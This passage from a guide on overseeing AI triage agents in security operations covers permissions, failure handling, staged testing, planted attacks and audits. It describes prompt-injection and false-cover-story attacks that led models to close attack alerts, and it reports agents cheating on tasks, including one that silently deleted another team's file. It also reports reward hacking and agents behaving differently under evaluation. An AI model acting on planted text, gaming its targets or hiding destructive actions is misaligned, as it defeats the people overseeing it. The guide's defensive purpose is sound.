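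In *Dynamic Reasoning*, planted instructions caused Flash-Lite to close one case and Gemini 4 to close none. False cover stories worked better. The prompt told both models to treat every field as untrusted data, but that didn't help, because a cover story is false data rather than an instruction. A filter that looks for instructions would miss it for the same reason. The best check is to compare the cover story with a record the attacker can't write, such as a change ticket that someone else approved.

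Besides limiting how much free text the model reads, a team can label each piece of text with its origin. Pandey and Bhujang also recommend requiring the model to cite the fields that support a verdict that an alert is harmless. None of these measures is fully reliable, so the team must set the agent's permissions on the assumption that someone will eventually mislead it.

*Dynamic Reasoning* shows how much a fixed policy can help. Its full system sent any alert with a risk score of 0.9 or more straight to an analyst, bypassing the model. The model could close other alerts only if it reported a confidence of at least 0.9. Over three simulated periods, the system detected 127 attacks, and 102 of them reached analysts regardless of the model's decisions. Gemini 4 closed the alerts for none of the other 25, but in three later periods it closed the alerts for four of the 23 attacks that depended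 on its decision.

The policy still depended on the model for those remaining attacks. When a small fine-tuned model replaced Gemini, it reported a confidence of 0.9 on every answer, so the confidence rule blocked nothing. It lost 15 of the 25. A risk score calculated outside the model is a better basis for a guardrail than the model's own confidence.

### Stopping safely

When an agent is uncertain, it should stop and pass the alert to a person. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend making this the default. They also recommend "graceful degradation", in which the agent keeps doing part of its work when something fails. An agent can do both if it continues to collect facts but leaves the decision to a person.

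| Event | What the record should contain | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Search finds nothing | Source, search terms, period and "no records" | Other lookups continue, and the question stays open |
| Query fails | Error message and number of attempts | Analyst receives the alert with the lookup marked "failed" |
| Agent runs out of time | Which lookups finished and which didn't | Analyst receives the partial note |
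| Data is missing | Time of the newest record in that source | Analyst receives the alert with the gap marked |
| Alert type is unfamiliar | Name of the detection rule | Alert goes straight to an analyst |

A script should handle the last case by comparing the rule's name with an approved list before the agent starts. Otherwise the model would have to identify alerts it can't interpret, and it may get this wrong. A timer outside the agent should also release any alert the agent hasn't finished within, say, five minutes, because a crashed agent can't escalate anything.

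Empty and failed searches need separate labels because "no forwarding rules found" is weak evidence that the account is safe, while "mailbox search failed" is no evidence. AIDA, the system that Tsegai and colleagues designed, labels them separately and treats an empty result as an unresolved gap unless it supports a harmless explanation. Even correct labels don't guarantee a correct verdict. Four of AIDA's seven missed attack alerts involved an empty search.

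A search can also run without errors and still mislead. If a laptop stopped sending logs yesterday, a search for today's activity will run normally and find nothing. The search should check when the source last received a record from that laptop. It should also report whether it reached a limit, such as 1,000 results, because the important entry may have been left out.

Escalating every failure can create a lot of work. If each of six lookups fails 1% of the time, independently of the others, at least one will fail for about 5.9% of alerts (1 − 0.99⁶), or 176 a month at this company. Retrying each failed lookup once would cut that to about two a month if the second attempt were also independent. A retry wouldn't help during an outage, when every attempt fails for the same reason.

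### When the agent is down

An outage does more harm if the company has come to depend on the agent. For example, if 100 alerts arrive each day and an analyst needs 5 minutes for each one with the agent's enrichment and 15 without it, a day-long outage adds about 17 hours of analyst work.

| | Team with 16 hours a day for triage | Team with 9 hours a day |
|---|---:|---:|
| Alerts handled per day with the agent | 192 | 108 |
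| Alerts handled per day without it | 64 | 36 |
| Backlog after a two-day outage | 72 | 128 |
| Time to clear the backlog afterwards | Less than a day | 16 days |

If a company cuts its triage hours to match the agent's speed, the smaller team can manage the normal workload but has almost no spare capacity to catch up. A short outage will probably cause weeks of delay.

The company also has to choose what happens to the waiting alerts. *Dynamic Reasoning* compared similar options for overloaded detection software. Queuing everything preserved every attack but caused delays of hours or days, while dropping the excess kept the delay to about a minute but lost attacks. Dropping only the least useful data preserved detection but couldn't limit the delay once the remaining load was too large.

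The safest approach is to keep every alert and change the order in which analysts review them. Analysts should start with the rules and accounts where a delay would do most harm, while scripts continue the fixed lookups that don't need a model. Nobody should close alerts just because they are old. Switching to a backup model is safe only if the team has tested it on the same task, since models can differ greatly in what they miss. The team should also investigate any sudden rise in alerts just before an outage, because someone may have overloaded the agent on purpose.

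### A one-page permission sheet

The agencies want organisations to assign responsibility for an agent's errors clearly. "The security team" is too vague, because each member can assume that someone else is watching. The sheet should give the name and job title of one person who has the authority to accept the risk and withdraw the agent. Buying the agent from a vendor doesn't transfer this responsibility. OpenAI holds vendors responsible for protecting any credentials they store, and customers responsible for deciding what access to grant and checking that the limits work.

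The sheet below is for the invented company's sign-in agent.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task | Add facts to unusual-sign-in alerts and request messages to the employees concerned |
| Who answers for it | Head of security operations, by name, with a named deputy |
| Who can switch it off | Any analyst on duty, without asking first |
| Identity | Its own service account, which no person or other agent uses |
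| May read | The alert; the user's sign-ins, mailbox rules and file activity for the past 30 days; device inventory; approved VPN addresses; the user's job title; the user's booked city on a given date |
| May do | Add a note to the alert; request one of three fixed messages |
| May never do | Close, merge or reprioritise alerts; change accounts, devices, detection rules or logs; write message text or choose a recipient; contact anyone outside the company; run commands; change its own permissions; give work to another agent |
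| Untrusted text | Browser descriptions, attempted usernames, file names, mailbox-rule names and old case notes |
| Credentials | Valid for 15 minutes and one system; a proxy holds them outside the agent's environment |
| Outbound traffic | The model provider and the internal systems needed for this task |
| Limits | One message per alert; 20 messages an hour; 15 lookups and five minutes per alert |
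| Employee replies | A script reads the button the employee pressed; "no", a failed delivery or ten minutes without an answer escalates the alert |
| Log | The gateway records every lookup, message and refused request in the SIEM |
| If something fails | Mark the gap and pass the alert to an analyst; never describe a failed search as empty |
| If the agent is down | Scripts continue the fixed lookups; analysts handle administrator accounts first; no alert closes because of its age |

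Each line of the sheet should correspond to a setting that someone can inspect. "May never close alerts" means the service account lacks permission to close alerts in the SIEM. A nightly script can compare the account's actual permissions with the sheet. If they differ, the script should suspend the agent and notify the person named at the top.

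## Testing an agent, then widening or withdrawing its authority

Permissions limit the harm an agent can do, but the team still has to find out how often the agent is wrong. ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies recommend introducing agents in phases and gradually increasing their access and autonomy. They also recommend evaluating agents continuously to decide when to expand or reduce their scope. They leave each organisation to set the conditions for these changes, which it should do before it sees any results.

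### Four stages

| Stage | What the agent does | Start when | Move on when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Decides on past alerts | Someone has signed the permission sheet | It misses no known attack, and analysts have re-examined its disagreements with old decisions |
| Shadow mode | Decides on live alerts, with no effect | The team has stopped changing the model, instructions and tools | It misses no planted attack, and its lookups work on live data |
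| Proposals | Recommends a decision that a person approves or rejects | Analysts have time to check every proposal | It still misses no planted attack, and analysts reject proposals that are wrong |
| Unaided action | Closes one type of alert, with audits | The team has rehearsed taking the authority away | Never: the tests and audits continue |

Many tasks should stop before the last stage. For example, an enrichment agent needs replay and shadow mode, but it has no decisions to make on its own.

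In shadow mode, analysts handle the same alerts without seeing the agent's verdicts, so the team gets two separate opinions on each alert. The agencies warn that agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation, so the agent shouldn't be able to tell that it is being tested. The team should give it its normal instructions and let the gateway discard its requests.

Analysts may dislike the proposal stage. In *Human-Automation Preferences in Security Operations Centers*, Tilbury and Flowerday (2025) surveyed 720 analysts, who favoured either entirely human or fully automated handling and showed little interest in sharing the work. Tilbury and Flowerday still advise introducing automation gradually. An end date may make the stage easier to accept, but it shouldn't become a reason to skip the conditions.

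### What replay can't show

Replaying past alerts takes little work because the alerts and the analysts' decisions already exist. But some of those decisions were mistakes. If an analyst wrongly closed an attack alert in March, the archive lists it as harmless, and an agent that also closes it appears to be right.

Such mistakes may be common. *SIR-Bench* (2026), a test for agents that investigate incidents, says that experienced analysts typically detect 85–90% of real attacks when they are short of time and information. Suppose an archive contains 100 attack alerts, of which analysts escalated 88 and closed 12. If agents were scored against those decisions, one that escalated all 100 would appear to have raised 12 false alarms, while one that copied every decision would get a perfect score despite missing 12 attacks.

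Analysts should therefore investigate every alert on which the agent's verdict differs from the archived one, without knowing which verdict is the agent's. They should also investigate a random sample of the alerts that were closed in both, because comparing verdicts doesn't reveal shared mistakes.

Replay can also give the agent information that nobody had at the time. A malicious file that no database recognised in March may be in all of them by June, and the old ticket may contain the analyst's verdict. The team should remove the verdict and, where it can, limit each lookup to records from before the alert. Some logs may have expired since the alert, which would make the test harder than the real work.

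### How many attack alerts a test needs

If an agent's true miss rate is *p*, the chance that it catches all of *n* independent attack alerts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the miss rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

| Attack alerts tested, with none missed | Upper limit on the miss rate |
|---:|---:|
| 30 | 10% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 150 | 2% |
| 300 | 1% |

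A team therefore needs to test the agent on about 300 attack alerts without a miss to support a claim that its miss rate is below 1%. If the agent misses one, the upper limit on the miss rate rises to about 4.7 ÷ *n*, and the team needs about 475 alerts.

At three attack alerts a month, the invented company would take more than eight years to collect 300. The alerts also have to be independent. If the 300 came from ten attacks that each set off 30 similar alerts, the test would be closer to ten cases than to 300, and ten cases without a miss can only support an upper limit of about 26% on the miss rate.

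### Planted attacks and random audits

A team that can't wait for real attacks can test the agent with simulated ones. For example, a tester might create a scheduled task on a live server that downloads a harmless file from an unfamiliar website. A detection rule raises an alert, and the agent handles it along with the rest of the queue. This tests the whole process, including the logs and lookups, and the team knows the right answer in advance.

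The tests should vary the command, server, account and time of day, because running one script 300 times mostly tests one case. Account names shouldn't contain the word "test", and the agent shouldn't be able to see a calendar entry about the exercise. One person on duty needs the list of planted attacks, so that an escalation doesn't become a company-wide emergency. Before dismissing an escalation, that person should check that it matches the exact server and minute of a planted attack, since a real intruder may arrive during the exercise.

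A planted attack can only imitate methods the team knows about, but a random audit can find problems the team didn't expect, because an analyst picks closed alerts at random and investigates each one from the beginning without reading the agent's reasoning.

However, audits are a poor measure of the miss rate when attacks are rare. If analysts audit 300 of the company's 2,900 closures in a month and find no errors, the same formula gives an upper limit of 29 wrong closures, far more than the three attack alerts the company receives.

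Audits are better at finding closures based on faulty evidence, such as a failed search that the agent treated as finding nothing, or a change ticket for a different server. These faults are more common than missed attacks and often come before them. If 5% of closures have such a fault, an audit of 60 closures has a 95% chance of finding at least one.

| | Planted attacks | Random audits |
|---|---|---|
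| What they measure | Miss rate for known methods | Share of closures with faulty evidence |
| What they leave open | Methods that nobody thought to test | Miss rate, when attacks are rare |
| What can spoil them | The agent recognises the tests | The auditor reads the agent's reasoning first |

### When approval stops being a check

Suppose an agent makes 2,000 proposals a day and four analysts on eight-hour shifts have to approve them:

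4 × 8 × 3,600 seconds ÷ 2,000 = 58 seconds each

This assumes that the analysts take no breaks and do nothing else, not even investigate the alerts they escalate. At 3,000 alerts a day, which Fuchs gives as a typical minimum for large companies, they would have 38 seconds per alert.

A real check takes much longer. In *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) timed analysts at a university SOC who worked with an agent that gathered evidence and drafted reports. The fastest of the three regular users took a median of 7.6 minutes per ticket, and the slowest took 20.6. These times include waiting for the agent and any interruptions. Even at 7.6 minutes per ticket, four analysts would finish only about 250 tickets in a day.

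If a proper check takes five minutes, the four analysts can do 384 a day, or 19% of the 2,000 proposals. The team can reduce the number of proposals by closing more alerts with fixed rules. It can also have the analysts check 384 properly and let the agent decide the other 1,616 alone, provided the agent meets the conditions for unaided closing. If the analysts instead approve all 2,000 in 58 seconds each, the agent is making most of the decisions, even though they are recorded as a person's.

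The analyst may also be blamed for the AI's mistakes. SecureWorld's *Why AI Is Actually Increasing the Cognitive Load on Cyber Teams* gives survey figures from ISC2, a professional association. When an AI mistake causes a security failure, 50% of organisations hold the human decision-maker accountable, and about 18% have no clear answer. Accountability may encourage analysts to be careful, but it doesn't give them more time.

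A team can measure how well analysts review the agent's proposals by planting wrong ones. A tester stages an attack, and the system shows the analyst a proposal to close the resulting alert, with a plausible reason. If analysts approve five out of 20 such proposals, their review catches about 75% of the agent's mistakes. These trials test the analysts, so they don't count towards the agent's score.

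### Over-reliance among security analysts

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds evidence of it in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis. The report also notes that the strength of the bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and who is accountable, so results from hospitals may not apply to a SOC.

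*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) examined SOC practitioners' views on language models. Participants ranked over-reliance as a greater concern than hallucination. Their main fear was a missed attack, whereas earlier research had found more concern about false alarms. Many still wanted to adopt the models because of competitive pressure. The study measured opinions and leaves for future work an experiment comparing analysts with and without AI help under time pressure.

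*AI tools boost speed & accuracy for security analysts in SOCs* (Williams, 2025) reports on a Cloud Security Alliance study in which more than 140 analysts investigated alerts with or without an AI platform. Those who used the platform were faster and more accurate. Over-reliance on the AI can still be a problem even if average accuracy rises, because it matters most when the AI is wrong.

The university study shows how analysts treat an agent in daily work. The agent, called the Companion, could read records but not change anything. Two researchers who worked in the SOC used it first, then offered it to experienced analysts for four months. Banstola and colleagues compared the Companion's drafts for 108 tickets with what the analysts filed.

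| What happened to the draft | Tickets |
|---|---:|
| Analyst reused some or all of the text | 98 (91%) |
| Analyst kept the recommended action | 74 (69%) |
| Analyst kept the verdict | 72 (67%) |
| Analyst deleted the Companion's stated uncertainty | 26 (24%) |

Banstola and colleagues see signs that analysts stayed vigilant. Analysts often changed the Companion's verdict, and one caught an invented web address by asking the Companion where it had come from. But nearly all the changes made the verdict less alarming. The Companion called 40 tickets uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of these as benign. In all seven outright conflicts, the Companion called the ticket malicious and the analyst called it benign.

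The published counts also imply that analysts agreed with all 38 of the Companion's benign verdicts. The Companion may have been right every time, but the records would look the same if it had missed an attack and the analysts had accepted its verdict. Approval is most needed to catch attacks that are wrongly closed as benign. Banstola and colleagues acknowledge that the analysts had seen the Companion's reasoning and so weren't independent judges of its accuracy.

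The analysts often had context that the Companion lacked. Of the 26 uncertain tickets they closed as benign, 15 involved a tunnelling service that students at the university commonly use. Closing these tickets was probably right in most cases, although an intruder using the same service would benefit from the habit.

Analysts rarely used the Companion until it began attaching screenshots of its lookups. They used it on three tickets in the first four weeks and 105 in the following two months. A screenshot is quick to check and proves that a lookup took place, but it doesn't show whether the Companion missed a lookup it should have made.

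When analysts check an agent's work less, their trust in it can look justified even if it isn't. *A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025) describes an assistant called CyberAlly, whose users at first verified every suggestion by hand and later stepped in only when necessary, and attributes the change to CyberAlly's accuracy. Planting wrong suggestions would help show whether analysts in such a team had learned when to trust the assistant or had stopped checking its suggestions properly.

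### Loss of skill

By the end of the university study, one analyst said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." Analysts who stop investigating by hand may get worse at it, though the comment may only show that the tool was useful.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) reviews research on sustained AI use and finds declines in critical thinking, vigilance and the ability to recognise when something is wrong. Experts also rely too much on AI, especially just outside their own field. Most of this evidence comes from other kinds of work. For cybersecurity, *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) argues that operators who have lost skills may be unable to step in when an attacker manipulates the AI, and that automating entry-level work removes the training that produces experts. The paper does not measure these effects, but triage is the kind of entry-level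 work it describes.

A team can guard against both problems by having each analyst handle some alerts every week without the agent. If four analysts each spend two hours a week on this, at 15 minutes an alert, they will investigate 32 alerts a week. The team can also use these alerts to test the agent by taking them from the audit sample. New analysts should do more of this work because they haven't yet learned the skills that others might lose.

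### Why closure counts and speed make bad targets

If a manager sets an agent a target of closing 90% of alerts, or of averaging two minutes per alert, the agent can meet either target by searching less and closing more. The agencies give a similar example, in which an agent told to maximise a system's uptime disables security updates because they require reboots.

Agents do take such shortcuts. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one run, an agent that had to free space in a shared store deleted a 9,100 MB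 file that another team was using and did not report it.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---:|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Small differences between models may be due to chance. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. The scenarios aren't triage tasks, so a score of 0.8% doesn't mean that an agent will cheat on eight of every 1,000 alerts. The ranking is a reason to test some models more carefully, but even the lowest scores are above zero.

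What an agent knows about its target also affects whether it cheats. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents based on six leading models. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% cheated.

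Triage agents often read how earlier cases ended, so they could repeat a careless closure in later cases. If a team withdraws an agent for taking shortcuts, it should also remove that agent's closure notes from the history its replacement will read, because marking them as wrong may not stop the replacement from copying them.

Monitoring will find only some of the cheating. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) uses a language model to look for cheating in its cyber tests, and treats the rates it finds as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases. Giving the agent no numerical target is safer. The team can judge the agent by its results on planted attacks and audits, and by how quickly real attacks reach an analyst. The number of alerts it closes and how fast it closes them are still useful for working out costs.

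### Changes that require a new test

A test result applies only to the combination of model, instructions, tools and data tested. Tsegai and colleagues achieved a far lower miss rate with AIDA than with older designs that used the same model, and a different change could raise it by just as much.

| Change | What could go wrong | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model, or a vendor's update to the current one | New behaviour with the same permissions, as with Anthropic's incident agent | All planted attacks, then shadow mode |
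| New instructions | A fix for false alarms makes the agent close attack alerts | All planted attacks |
| New tool | Two harmless tools become harmful together | Permission tests, then planted attacks |
| New or altered data source | A renamed field makes every search come back empty | Each lookup, then a replay of recent alerts |
| New or altered detection rule | The agent receives alerts it has never handled | Replay onwards, as for a new task |

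Model updates are easy to overlook. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* found that practitioners had little interest in whether a model's behaviour might drift over time. A team should ask its vendor to keep the model version fixed and announce changes in advance. If the vendor won't, the team can run ten planted attacks every week and treat any change in the results as an unannounced update.

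The agencies recommend keeping earlier versions so that a team can return to one that worked. A saved version should include the model, instructions, tools and thresholds together, because old instructions are untested with a new model. If the vendor has retired the old model, the work has to go back to people.

### Reasons to withdraw authority at once

Other events should end the agent's authority before anyone has investigated the cause:

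- The agent closes, or proposes to close, the alert for a real or planted attack.
- It tries an action that its permission sheet forbids, even if the system blocks the attempt.
- It follows text that an outsider planted in the data.
- Its activity log has a gap, or someone else has used its credentials.
- The model or instructions have changed without a test.
- Nobody has done the audits for two weeks, or the person who answers for the agent has left without a replacement.

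The agencies also recommend automatically restricting an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. A script can detect most of these events, and the agent can be switched off in the remaining cases.

Suspending an agent after a single miss will sometimes remove a good one. An agent with a true miss rate of 1% has a 45% chance of missing at least one of 60 planted attacks. Suspension should therefore be routine and easy to reverse. The agent goes back to shadow mode while the team finds out whether the miss was a rare slip or a sign that the agent can't recognise a whole class of attacks.

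### A 90-day plan for one task

Suppose the company wants an agent to close alerts about scheduled tasks on its servers when an approved change ticket explains the task. After the fixed checks, 20 of these alerts a day reach the agent. Analysts now spend ten minutes on each. The people and figures are invented.

- **Helen Marsh**, head of security operations, answers for the agent and decides whether it moves to the next stage. Her deputy is Owen Tate.
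- **Ruth Bello**, a detection engineer, runs the tests but can't approve a move.
- **Colin Frayne**, a senior analyst, leads the audits and can veto a move.
- **Any analyst on duty** can withdraw the agent's authority.

| Days | Stage | Work | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–15 | Replay | 600 past alerts and 60 recorded test attacks | No misses in the final run; analysts have re-examined all disagreements and 100 shared closures |
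| 16–45 | Shadow mode | 600 live alerts and 75 planted attacks | No misses; the agent labels every failed lookup correctly |
| 46–75 | Proposals | 600 live alerts, 75 planted attacks and 20 planted wrong proposals | No misses; analysts reject at least 18 of the wrong proposals |
| 76–90 | Unaided closing | 300 live alerts, 30 planted attacks and five audits a day | Helen's decision on day 90 |

Ruth can adjust the instructions during replay, so the 60 recorded attacks don't count as evidence. She changes nothing from day 16 onward. By day 75, the agent will have faced 150 planted attacks. If it has missed none, the upper limit on its miss rate is 2%.

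Helen chose 2% after considering what a miss would cost. If real attackers set off three of these alerts a year and each miss costs $200,000, a 2% miss rate means an expected loss of $12,000 a year. She treats this as a rough figure because real attacks may be harder to recognise than Ruth's. Testing against a 1% limit would take another 150 planted attacks.

The plan may well take longer than 90 days. An agent with a true miss rate of 1% has only a 22% chance of passing all 150 tests. If it misses one and Ruth changes its instructions, the count restarts. Helen shouldn't waive the condition to meet the date, because an agent whose failure was ignored would get the same authority as one that passed by luck.

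Testing uses some of the time the agent saves. If the agent closes 16 of the 20 alerts a day, analysts save 160 minutes. Five audits at 15 minutes each take 75 minutes and two planted attacks take another 20, which leaves a net saving of 65 minutes. With 200 alerts a day, the same share closed and the same amount of testing, the company would save about 25 hours a day. For a rule with only a few alerts a day, testing would take more time than the agent saves.

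The team writes the rollback before day 1:

1. The analyst on duty removes the agent's permission to close alerts, then tells Helen.
2. All new alerts of this type go to analysts. The agent stops adding notes as well if its lookups may be at fault.
3. Ruth saves the logs and the current version before anyone changes them.
4. Analysts reopen everything the agent has closed since day 76, starting with servers that hold customer data. By day 90 this could be 240 alerts, or 40 hours' work at ten minutes each.
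5. Ruth removes the agent's closure notes from the history that other agents read.
6. Helen decides in writing whether to restore the last version that passed and return it to shadow mode, or to end the trial.

On day 75, Colin asks an analyst who hasn't seen the rollback procedure to carry out its first two steps. If the agent can still close a test alert ten minutes later, it doesn't start closing alerts unaided.

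On day 90, Helen can extend the agent's authority for another three months, return the agent to making proposals only, or stop the agent. She can't use this evidence to extend its authority to other alert types, because each type has to start again at replay. If she signs nothing, the agent's permission to close alerts expires at midnight.
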